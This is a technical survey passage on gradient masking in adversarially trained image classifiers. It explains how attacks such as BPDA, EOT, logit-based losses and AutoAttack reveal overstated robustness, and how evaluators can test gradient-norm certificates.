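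Evaluating the penalty at a one-step adversarial example made the gradients dense again, with 3,069 non-zero entries on average, but did not completely remove the masking. The next table compares this version with adversarial training on the same architecture and budget. Auto-PGD is a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the "logit ratio" is a loss that doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by the same number.

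| Attack | SOAR, one-step start | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.1% | 42.9% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 53.4% | 41.6% |
| Auto-PGD, logit ratio | 18.3% | 39.0% |
| FAB, which looks for the nearest boundary | 20.2% | 39.7% |
| Square Attack, no gradients | 35.9% | 47.8% |
| SimBA, no gradients | 68.6% | 47.3% |

SOAR has higher accuracy than adversarial training in three of these rows, but a failed attack doesn't show that a model is robust. Each model's robust accuracy can be no higher than its lowest accuracy under any attack, which is 18.3% for SOAR and 39.0% for adversarial training. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, SOAR's accuracy fell from 51.4% when the attack used cross-entropy to 1.0% when it used the logit ratio. Counting zeros in the gradient would not have revealed the problem, and neither would SimBA, which uses no gradients but was too weak an attack.

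Ma and colleagues suggest that SOAR may rely partly on gradient masking, but argue that masking can't explain all of the improvement because accuracy did not fall to zero. That seems right for the ℓ∞ budget, where an ordinary network had almost no accuracy left. It is less certain whether a gradient norm at the images would overstate this version's robustness. The count of non-zero entries doesn't show how large they are, and the average confidence of 97.7%, compared with 70.3% after adversarial training, suggests that many loss gradients were still very small.

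### Why adversarial training makes gradients sparser

Adversarial training also produces gradients with many small entries, but for a different reason. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, study a variant that adds an explicit penalty to the ordinary loss. For an image with label 1, the penalty is proportional to

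f(x) − (the lowest value of f within distance ε of x),

where f is the network's output. For label 0, it uses the highest value instead. When ε is small, the largest change an ℓ∞ attacker can cause is about ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm, by the same reasoning as in the three-pixel example. The penalty therefore becomes an ℓ1 penalty on the gradient.

An ℓ1 penalty favours sparse vectors. The gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same Euclidean length, but their ℓ1 norms are 7 and 5. If two models with these gradients fit the data equally well, training against an ℓ∞ attacker favours the second.

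Lunk and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the numbers of training examples and hidden units grow and ε shrinks to zero, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest achievable loss. Among such classifiers, it minimises the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient plus a measure of how large the network's weights have to be. The theorem describes a limit, and real training sets may not be close to it. If ε = n^(−1/3) for n examples, which is one of the suggested choices, a quantity that must approach zero is still about 5.9 at CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

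A two-dimensional experiment shows the preference. Labels inside a central square were assigned by coin flip, so the data didn't determine where the boundary should go there. Ordinary training produced a very irregular boundary in that square. Training against ℓ∞ attacks produced a much simpler one, with sections parallel to the axes, where only one input matters. Training against ℓ2 attacks also produced a simple boundary, but it was roughly diagonal, as the theory predicts.

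The effect on images is modest. In one experiment, Lunk and colleagues trained networks with 4,096 hidden units to tell frogs from ships. They measured the sparsity of the networks' gradients on a scale from 0, where all entries have the same size, to 1, where only one is non-zero. The score was 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the explicit penalty. The scale depends on the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm, so a gradient that scores 0.12 is as concentrated as one with about 2,390 equal entries and 680 zeros. One that scores 0.20 is as concentrated as one with about 1,980 equal entries and the rest zeros. Independent random numbers from a normal distribution would score about 0.21, so the gradients from adversarial training and the explicit penalty are sparse only relative to those from ordinary training.

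Larger networks, ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on ImageNet, also had gradients with lower ℓ1 norms and more entries close to zero when the training budget was larger. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, had little effect on sparsity. ℓ2 adversarial training changed the ℓ1 norm but did not make the gradients sparser, which supports the explanation that sparsity comes from the ℓ∞ threat model.

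This sparsity differs from SOAR's in two ways. First, the penalty depends on the lowest or highest output in the whole ball, so a flat spot next to a steep drop is penalized as much as the drop. SOAR's original version used only the gradient and curvature at the image. Second, most entries in the adversarially trained ResNet-50's gradient were very small, but very few were exactly zero, so an attacker could still use the gradient's sign at nearly every pixel.

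A gradient norm measured at the images could still overstate robustness after adversarial training, because the network is not linear over the whole perturbation ball. Rounding the gradient's small entries to zero would overstate it further.

### Threshold filters on MNIST

In one case, adversarial training produced gradients of exactly zero that were accurate for one attacker but misleading for another. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 and found that it used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. Combined with the ReLU, such a filter outputs zero until a pixel's value passes a threshold.

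Suppose 100 pixels are blank and the margin is

0.5 − 5·Σ max(0, x_i − 0.4).

Raising every pixel by 0.3 doesn't change the prediction, so this classifier is robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of that size. But the gradient is zero at the blank image, so the claimed radius is infinite for every norm, while the true ℓ∞ distance to a different prediction is 0.401. An ℓ2 attacker can change the prediction by raising one pixel by slightly more than 0.5, even though the ineffective change of 0.3 to all 100 pixels has an ℓ2 norm of 3.

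Mądry and colleagues found that PGD greatly overestimated the ℓ2 robustness of their MNIST network. An attack that uses only the predicted labels was much more effective, and they suggested that the network's threshold filters were masking the gradient. The filters had removed adversarial examples within the ℓ∞ budget used for training, but a gradient norm measured at the images would overstate robustness for larger ℓ∞ budgets and for ℓ2 attacks.

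### Unstable runs of TRADES

TRADES is a popular form of adversarial training that penalises the difference between the network's outputs on a clean image and on an attacked one. It usually produces informative gradients. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, a TRADES network had 45.4% accuracy under PGD and 40.3% under the strongest part of AutoAttack, a fairly ordinary gap.

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that some TRADES runs end with PGD accuracy far above their AutoAttack accuracy, and identifies gradient masking as the cause. The gap appeared more often with small batches, high learning rates, a low weight on the robustness penalty and datasets with more classes. Some affected runs later returned to normal without intervention. A good result from one run therefore doesn't guarantee a good result from another. Gradient norms measured at the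 images may well be misleading for the masked runs, though a gap between two attacks doesn't by itself show how large the gradients are.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Masking can also appear without a gradient penalty. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network guessed a class and received a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Half of the guesses were uniformly random, and the rest were sampled from the network's predicted probabilities.

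They attribute the effect on gradients to the noise in this procedure. Under their reward, though, only correct guesses contribute, and each contributes the usual cross-entropy gradient. With ten classes, the method is on average the same as cross-entropy training with each image weighted by 0.05 + 0.5p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, so it gives less weight to images the network finds difficult. Training also lasted 2,000 epochs instead of 100, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to reinforcement learning alone.

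Their main test used PGD on CIFAR-10 with a very large ℓ2 budget of 7, equivalent to changing every pixel value by 32 grey levels. The CW attack described earlier needed an average distance of less than 1 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. A six-layer network trained by reinforcement learning still had 55.8% accuracy, compared with 5.0% for the same architecture trained normally.

Perturbations computed on the normally trained network lowered the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.3%. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from the attack failing, as Zou and colleagues recognise. The two networks scored 16.7% and 15.4% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and 12.0% and 11.6% after the full AutoAttack sequence.

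The measured gradients show why PGD failed. During the attack on the normally trained network, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. For the other network, the similarity was about −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before. That network's gradient norm along the attack path was also only about 0.1, compared with 0.6 for the normally trained network.

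At the original images, however, the average ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient was 1.95 after reinforcement learning and 2.16 after normal training. All else equal, a radius based on these norms would be only about 11% larger for the reinforcement-learning network. Such a radius would have exaggerated that network's advantage much less than PGD did, because the masking mostly appeared once the attack had moved away from the original image. The radius could still be far too large for both networks.

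Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave a more lasting improvement. Accuracy was 32.4% after the AutoAttack sequence, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training alone. Even this network's gradients were partly masked, since at the ℓ2 budget of 7 its accuracy was 48.6% under direct PGD but 22.6% under transferred perturbations.

### ConjMask

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, observed that misclassified images tend to have a larger absolute cosine similarity between the image and its loss gradient. Their method, ConjMask, hides certain pixels during training to try to reduce this similarity and make the network robust.

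ConjMask starts with a normally trained network and selects training images that the network gets wrong or classifies with a confidence below 0.2. For each image, it normalises the pixel values and gradient entries within each colour channel, then multiplies each pixel value by its gradient entry. It partly replaces the pixels whose products are largest in absolute value with random noise, and trains on the result. At test time the network receives the whole image, so ConjMask doesn't drop any coordinates from the final classifier.

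The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. "LogitReg" adds a penalty on the spread of the logits. Later in training, it also adds a term that compares the network's outputs on the masked image and on a uniform grey one.

| Network | Training | PGD, 20 steps | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 44.1% | 43.9% | 42.3% |
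| ResNet-18 | ConjMask | 77.6% | 77.0% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-18 | ConjMask + LogitReg | 62.7% | 36.9% | 43.3% |
| ViT-Tiny | TRADES | 33.0% | 32.5% | 35.5% |
| ViT-Tiny | ConjMask | 39.2% | 29.5% | 14.0% |
| ViT-Tiny | ConjMask + LogitReg | 43.2% | 14.6% | 15.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | TRADES | 56.9% clean; 30.7% | 30.5% | 28.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ConjMask | 69.1% | 68.3% | 0.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ConjMask + LogitReg | 48.5% | 21.9% | 28.4% |

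Zhang and colleagues present ConjMask as a test of their theory, not a complete defence, and describe its robustness as specific to the attack's objective. But whether an image has an adversarial example within 8/255 doesn't depend on the loss used to find it. The ResNet-18 trained with ConjMask therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 1.3%, and the 77% measures how often cross-entropy attacks fail on it.

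LogitReg improves the worst result for all three networks, but these results are still below the worst ones for TRADES. Zhang and colleagues compare the ResNet-18's 43.3% accuracy under the logit-ratio attack with 42.3% for TRADES, but an attacker would choose cross-entropy instead and reduce the ResNet-18's accuracy to 36.9%. The 26-point gap between PGD and Auto-PGD is another warning sign, since both attacks use cross-entropy and the same budget.

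ConjMask's training objective doesn't directly control the size of the gradient, and cosine similarity ignores size, so the results can't show whether a gradient norm at the images would have overstated robustness. A saturated softmax would explain why cross-entropy attacks fail when ConjMask is used alone and do better when LogitReg limits the logits. If so, a radius based on the loss gradient would be far too large, while one based on the logits might not be.

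## How do attacks find adversarial examples when gradients are masked?

Attacks replace the masked gradient with a more useful guide, such as the gradient of a similar network, an average of many gradients, or measured changes in the classifier's output. The best replacement depends on why the original gradient fails. It doesn't have to be accurate, because the attacker can run the real classifier on the altered image and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, and the altered image lies within the claimed robustness radius, the claim is false.

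| Why the gradient fails | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| A layer, such as rounding, has no usable derivative | Use the derivative of a similar smooth layer (BPDA) |
| The classifier is random | Average the gradient over many random draws (EOT) |
| The softmax is saturated | Use a loss based on the logits |
| The loss is flat near the image | Start from random points nearby |
| The gradient carries no useful information | Transfer examples from another network, or use only the classifier's outputs |

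### BPDA on a rounding layer

The surrogate gradient that CLEVER's creators used comes from Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), an attack technique that Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. BPDA replaces the layer that masks the gradient with a smooth approximation, but only in the backward pass.

Suppose a classifier rounds each of three pixels to the nearest tenth, and its margin is

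2u₁ − u₂ + 2u₃ − 1.7,

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the rounded values. The true gradient is zero, so PGD started at the image doesn't move. BPDA treats the rounding as the identity in the backward pass, which gives the gradient (2, −1, 2). The attacker therefore lowers the first and third pixels and raises the second, here in steps of 0.04.

| | Pixel values | Rounded values | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
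| Original image | 0.52, 0.33, 0.68 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.4 |
| After one step | 0.48, 0.37, 0.64 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.1 |
| After two steps | 0.44, 0.41, 0.60 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | −0.1 |

The attack succeeds with an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.08. The true distance is 0.07, just enough to bring all three pixels to their rounding thresholds. Dividing the margin by the substitute gradient's norm gives a radius of 0.08, which is slightly too large, as with CLEVER's surrogate gradient.

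The stand-in doesn't have to be the identity. Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked, replaces each pixel value x with a list of l zeros and ones, in which the kth entry is 1 if x is greater than k/l. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Their stand-in for the kth entry is

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1),

which rises gradually instead of jumping. (They state that rounding this down gives back the encoding, but it has to be rounding up, since the first entry for 0.66 is 0.56 before rounding.)

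Keeping the real layer in the forward pass is important. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both passes, the attack on thermometer encoding was many times less effective, and the attack on another defence didn't work at all.

### Averaging over randomness

Expectation Over Transformation, or EOT, is the method mentioned earlier for attacking random masks. At each step of the attack, it averages the gradients from many random draws. This works because the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients:

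∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))],

where t is the random transformation.

In the random-mask defence, each mask keeps a pixel with probability 1/4. For a linear margin with weights w, the gradient from one mask is zero at about three quarters of the pixels, but the average over all masks is w/4. This average has the correct sign at every pixel, which is all that an ℓ∞ attack needs.

Averaging doesn't help if the attacker is optimising the wrong quantity. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined a detector that rejects an image if adding noise changes its logits too much. The detector's creators had tested it using PGD with EOT, but PGD makes the network unusually confident in the wrong class, which triggers the detector. Tramèr and colleagues instead optimised the image to match the logits of an ordinary image from another class. The creators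 had reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks, but its simpler version caught only 17% of these new ones. When Tramèr and colleagues added EOT to the new objective, the detector caught none.

### The 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, seven of which relied on obfuscated gradients. They used these techniques to break six of the seven completely and the other partially. The table gives the four whose accuracy under earlier attacks is easiest to compare.

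| Defence | Data | Accuracy under earlier attacks | Technique | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | BPDA | 0% |
| Compressing or reconstructing the image | ImageNet | Over 60% | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | BPDA | 9% |

The paper that proposed the resizing defence had dismissed an attack over more random choices as computationally impossible. The EOT attack succeeded even when Athalye and colleagues required it to fool the classifier in ten out of ten random draws. A fifth defence randomly switches off units inside the network, and its accuracy fell to 0% when the attack averaged only ten gradients per step.

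PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean the image before classification. Gradients through this cleaning step can vanish or explode, so BPDA treats the step as the identity function when computing gradients. An attack can also search only among images that the cleaning would leave unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues partially broke Defense-GAN, which replaces an MNIST image with a similar one from a generator. They found adversarial examples among the images the generator can produce, so a perfect version of the defence would leave them unchanged and fail to stop them. The real version finds replacements by imperfect optimisation, which often removes the perturbation by accident. The best attack on the real version succeeded on 45% of images.

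They couldn't reduce the claimed robustness of the other two defences, both forms of adversarial training. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust, because it had trained against a weak attack and hadn't learned to resist a stronger one. Its creators reported 80% accuracy for the combination, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone.

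### Losses that use the logits

Cross-entropy attacks fail when the softmax is saturated, as they did on the ballot network. If z_i is the logit of class i, p_i its probability and y the correct class, the gradient of cross-entropy is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i∇z_i,

where the sum is over the other classes. As p_y approaches 1, every coefficient approaches zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero at almost every coordinate. Dividing its logits by a constant changed no predictions, but it made PGD much more effective.

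Rounding can also distort a gradient without making it zero. If the correct class's logit is 20 above its only rival's, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the correct class's probability, p_y, to exactly 1 but still stores the rival's probability, 2 × 10⁻⁹. The computed gradient then includes the term that raises the rival's logit but not the term that lowers the correct class's logit. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies both this kind of rounding and values too small to store as reasons why cross-entropy attacks fail.

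The simplest alternative is the Carlini and Wagner loss, the largest wrong logit minus the correct one. With two classes, this is the logit difference from the ballot attack. However, its gradient still depends on the scale of the logits, so a defence with extreme scaling could mask it too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, which is the "logit ratio" loss in the earlier tables:

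−(z_y − largest other logit)/(largest logit − third-largest logit).

For logits of 20, 10 and 5, with the first class correct, the DLR is −10/15, or about −0.67. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 doesn't change it.

Yu and colleagues keep cross-entropy but first divide the logits by the gap between the top two, treating that gap as a constant. They then multiply by a number t chosen to keep the relative rounding error small. An earlier version of the method used t = 1. With two classes, the best choice by their error bound is the t that maximises t/(1 + eᵗ), which is about 1.28. The gradient at t = 1 is 97% as large, so the earlier choice was close to optimal in that case. They report that their loss gives stronger attacks than cross-entropy, the Carlini and Wagner loss, DLR and the earlier version on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

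The logit difference that worked on the two ResNet-20 ballot classifiers is DLR without its denominator, which needs a third logit. Mahmood and colleagues tested this loss on 12 greyscale image classifiers, including those two. When the attacker could change every pixel to any value, five of the 12 still had accuracies between 45% and 100% against attacks using cross-entropy, but all 12 fell to 0% against attacks using the logit difference.

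One of the five, a three-layer convolutional network trained on clear bubbles, had exactly 50% accuracy. In a separate check, PGD's first gradient was zero for all 500 marks tested but for none of the 500 blank bubbles. Half of the test images were marks, so the attack probably failed on the marks and succeeded on the blanks. The linear classifier and one of the two vision transformers had zero accuracy against an unlimited attacker, and for both, the two losses gave almost identical results at every budget.

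### Random starting points

If the loss is flat only close to the image, an attacker can start somewhere else. Take the earlier margin

0.5 − 10·max(0, x − 0.1),

which is flat at x = 0, and suppose the attacker may change x by up to 0.2. A quarter of the random starting points lie beyond the bend at 0.1, where the gradient points towards an adversarial example or the prediction has already changed. With ten random starts, the attack succeeds about 94% of the time.

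Random starts are much less effective when the bend occurs in one direction among thousands. In the earlier example with 3,072 inputs, only about one in 70 million random points in the ball lay beyond the bend. Random starts also help little when the network's softmax is saturated over most of the allowed region. Mahmood and colleagues warn that the ballot networks can still have zero gradients after the first step.

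Training can produce a flat region without saturating the softmax. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against one-step attacks from widely scattered starting points. Without label smoothing, which trains the network to give some probability to the wrong classes, its accuracy under PGD was 0%. When they used smoothing with a target probability of 25% for the correct class, accuracy rose to about 75%. That target corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 between the correct logit and each of the others, so the softmax is far from saturated. Naseer and colleagues attribute the increase to masking, and found a much smaller effect when they trained against ten-step attacks.

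Their attack uses a second, unmasked network as a guide. It still computes gradients through the target network, but its loss also steers the target's outputs in the direction that fools the guide. They argue that just transferring the guide's adversarial examples is less effective, because those perturbations depend partly on the guide's specific weights.

### Transfer and query-based attacks

Transfer attacks worked well on SOAR and on the classifier trained by reinforcement learning. They don't need the target's gradients, but they depend on the substitute network and the target having similar weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even networks with the same architecture can differ a lot internally when trained from different random weights. They estimate that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

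Query-based attacks run the target itself on many inputs. Some use its logits or probabilities, while others use only the predicted class. One method estimates the gradient from differences in the output. In the rounding example, changing the first pixel by 0.1 changes the margin by 0.2, so the estimated slope is 2, although the true derivative is zero. A change of 0.001 would usually leave the margin the same, so the attacker has to choose a change larger than the scale of the masking.

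Estimating the slope separately for each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 input values takes at least 3,073 runs of the network, while backpropagation takes one forward and one backward pass. Methods such as SignHunter and Square Attack need fewer runs because they change many pixels at once and keep the changes that bring the network closer to misclassifying the image.

### The k-winners-take-all defence

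Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, designed the k-winners-take-all networks mentioned earlier to make gradients useless. The strongest version replaced each ReLU layer with one that kept only the largest tenth of its values. A change in which values one layer keeps can alter the selection in later layers, so a tiny change in the input can make the output jump. Xiao and colleagues said they knew of no smooth approximation that would make BPDA possible, and they expected the errors of any such approximation to build up from layer to layer.

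The researchers mainly tested the network with attacks based on its own gradients. They also tried transfer attacks, which were weaker, and took this as evidence that gradient masking hadn't made the gradient-based attacks fail. But transfer attacks are often weak for other reasons. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that the researchers didn't test an attacker who has the training data and can query the network.

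Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps and found that the loss fluctuated sharply. The network's output was roughly constant within tiny regions and changed abruptly from one to the next, so the gradient inside one region gave little information about its neighbors. They then ran 100 steps, averaging the gradients at 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step, for a total of two million gradients per image. The table gives the lowest accuracy from each evaluation on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255.

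| Training | ReLU network, 2019 attacks | k-winners-take-all, 2019 attacks | k-winners-take-all, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 43.6% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

The new layer therefore appears to have removed almost all the benefit of adversarial training, although the comparison is limited because the ReLU network wasn't tested against the later attack. A gradient-norm certificate that claimed an ℓ∞ radius above 8/255 would be false for nearly every image these networks classify correctly.

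Averaging gradients won't work against every network whose output jumps. Tramèr and colleagues suggested estimating slopes from differences in the output, but the formula they print averages gradients from backpropagation. That average leaves out the jumps, which output differences include. Averaging can still work if the slopes between jumps contain some useful information, but behind a rounding layer every slope is zero, and so is their average.

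### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is the standard combination of attacks behind several earlier results. Croce and Hein designed it to need no tuning, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four parts:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a version of DLR that aims for one wrong class at a time.
- FAB, which looks for the nearest decision boundary instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget.
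- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set points, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stopped. This avoids guessing a step size, but the choice of loss function affects the results more. Across 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the best version of ordinary PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with DLR. Auto-PGD lowered these to 54.0% and 48.5%.

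In the ConjMask results, DLR was the better loss against one ResNet-18 and cross-entropy was better against the other, so one loss isn't enough. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it can still work when they are useless with any loss.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 publications. It found a lower accuracy than the original publication reported in all but two cases, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models. They recommend it as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a specific defence, can't be automated. They broke 13 defences, nearly all of which their creators had already tested with adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have worked on all 13.

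### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

A standard set of attacks can miss adversarial examples, as with a 2024 defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The defence makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, predicts the class from several layers of a network, and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then takes the third-highest score for each class. The gradient therefore passes through only a few of the predictions, and a small change to the image may change which ones.

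In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its creators' code. AutoAttack gave accuracies close to those published with that code. Zhang and colleagues then strengthened PGD in stages, using 100 test images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
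| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages predictions instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and steps and a logit loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from computing perturbations on a copy of the defence without CrossMax, then testing them on the complete defence. Unlike BPDA, which changes only the backward pass, this attack replaces the CrossMax rule in both the forward and backward passes. The perturbations transferred unusually well because the copy was almost identical to the target.

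Attacks can produce recognisable changes to an image even when a network isn't robust. Attacks on the defence that targeted "cat", for example, added cat-like features, as attacks on robust networks often do. The defence had seemed promising partly for this reason, but its robust accuracy was low.

In an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' work, a bug in the attack allowed perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget. For the corrected PGD attack, they saved the adversarial examples and tested them against the original defence with a separate program.

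### When the gradient picks the wrong pixels

Gradients are especially unreliable when an attacker may change only a few pixels but can give them any value. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes an attack for this threat model that uses the gradient to pick candidate changes, then uses the measured loss to decide whether to keep them.

A linear approximation of the margin can be inaccurate when an attack changes a whole pixel. If the pixel has C colour channels and λ bounds the margin's curvature with respect to them, the change in margin predicted from the gradient can be wrong by up to λC/2. For a colour image, where C = 3, changing the pixel is therefore guaranteed to reduce the margin only if the predicted reduction is greater than 1.5λ.

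The gradient's predictions were poor. Partway through the search, the correlation between the predicted and actual change from adding a pixel was 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. For two of the ImageNet networks, the gradient predicted that changing the top-ranked 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but changing them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. The pixels with the largest gradients were those where the network was least linear.

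The attack favours highly ranked pixels but often tries others. The sign of the gradient determines whether each colour value goes to its minimum or maximum. The attack then runs the network and accepts the change only if the loss improves. It also avoids retrying a pixel until it has accepted a change.

A simplified calculation shows why checking the loss matters. Suppose an attacker can change 20 of 1,024 pixels, 50 of the pixels help the attack, and success requires changing ten of those 50. If the gradient gives no information and the attacker accepts every suggested change without checking the loss, each set of pixels has at most about a one in 70 million chance of succeeding. Swapping one pixel at a time at random and keeping only improvements succeeds in about 300 steps on average, even starting with no helpful pixels. In the experiments, attacks that accepted every suggestion failed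 on 9 to 29 percentage points more images.

The usual benchmark for this threat model, sparse-AutoAttack, combines two gradient-based attacks with a random search. In 17 of 18 tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the new attack was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack or within one percentage point of it. The new attack was significantly stronger in eight tests and used less than half of the benchmark's maximum computation.

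These measurements concern large changes to individual pixels, so they don't show how well gradient rankings work for small changes across a whole image. But if the attacker can change any pixel completely, they are a good reason not to drop pixels from a calculation just because their gradient entries are small. Changing some of those pixels may lower the margin more than changing the ones at the top of the ranking.

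## How can strong attacks test a claimed certificate?

A strong attack can refute an image's certificate by finding an adversarial example inside the claimed radius, but failing to find one doesn't prove the radius correct. An evaluator should therefore compare each image's radius with the distance to the closest adversarial example found, using an attack that doesn't share the certificate's mistakes.

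### What counts as a refutation

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* distinguishes the radius that a program computes from the ideal radius in a proof. An attack tests the computed radius, so a counterexample may come from a mistake in the theorem, a bug in the code or a rounding error.

A certificate applies to the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. If a network misclassifies a cat as a dog and the certificate is valid, the network must also classify all nearby images as dogs. A nearby image that it classifies as a cat refutes the certificate, even though the new prediction is right. Tests of robust accuracy usually miss such cases because they count the original image as an error and don't attack it.

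### Averages can hide false radii

Comparing claimed radii with attack distances image by image can reveal false certificates that averages and overall accuracies hide. Suppose a method claims radii of 0.1 for image A and 0.5 for image B, and an attack finds adversarial examples at distances of 0.4 and 0.3. The radius for B is false because the attack succeeded inside it. Yet the average claimed radius is 0.3, which is below the average attack distance of 0.35. At a budget of 0.35, the method certifies only B and only A survives the attack, so certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are both 50%.

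Comparing averages across different classifiers can also mislead. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) describe a defence that passes images through randomly chosen filters before classifying them. Their ResNet-50 had 65.1% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, while a ResNet-50 with randomized smoothing had a certified accuracy of 56.0%. Only the certified figure is a proven bound. They warn that the two figures aren't equivalent, but they also describe their defence as outperforming the smoothed network.

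The attack and the certificate must also use the same units and limits. If a network begins by dividing pixel values by 0.25, a radius of 0.4 measured after that step is only 0.1 in the original pixel values. An adversarial example at a pixel distance of 0.2 is outside that radius, so it doesn't refute the certificate. An example with a pixel value of 1.1 also doesn't refute a claim that covers only values from 0 to 1.

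To avoid such errors, the evaluator can save the altered image in full precision, load it into the original classifier and measure the distance again. This would also catch a bug like the one that let perturbations exceed the budget tenfold in the attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

### A procedure for dropped coordinates

If the attacker can change the dropped coordinates, an evaluator can test a gradient-norm certificate in five steps:

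1. Recompute the gradient norm with every coordinate included.
2. Change each dropped coordinate by a small amount, measure the change in the margin, and compare the resulting slope with the derivative from the software. Repeat this with several step sizes.
3. Attack only the dropped coordinates.
4. Attack all the coordinates, starting from the original image and then from the best result of step 3.
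5. Shrink the successful perturbation as far as possible and compare its size with the claimed radius.

The earlier classifier has the margin 0.6x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ − 0.5, which equals 0.5 when all three inputs are 1. This time the gradient is missing its second entry. The remaining entries add up to 0.7, so the claimed ℓ∞ radius is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714.

If somebody removed the entry after computing the gradient, step 1 restores it and gives the correct radius of 0.5. If the code detaches x₂, the software still returns the gradient (0.6, 0, 0.1), so recomputing the norm changes nothing. Step 2 exposes the problem because the measured slope along x₂ is 0.3, while the software reports 0.

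Step 3 fails here because x₂ alone would have to fall by 1.67 to change the prediction, and it can fall by only 1. Step 4 succeeds and refutes the claimed radius, since lowering all three inputs by 0.6 brings the margin to −0.1. Step 5 estimates the size of the error with a search that repeatedly halves the interval. It tries 0.357, 0.536, 0.446, 0.491 and 0.513, and succeeds at 0.536 and 0.513. The claimed radius is therefore at least 1.39 times the true radius, and the exact factor is 1.43.

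Using the detached gradient in step 4 would have hidden the error. PGD would leave x₂ unchanged because its gradient entry is zero, and it would have to lower the other two inputs by 0.714 to reach the decision boundary. This is exactly the claimed radius, so the attack would seem to confirm that the certificate was both valid and as large as possible. The evaluator needs to use the slopes measured in step 2 or an attack designed for masked gradients.

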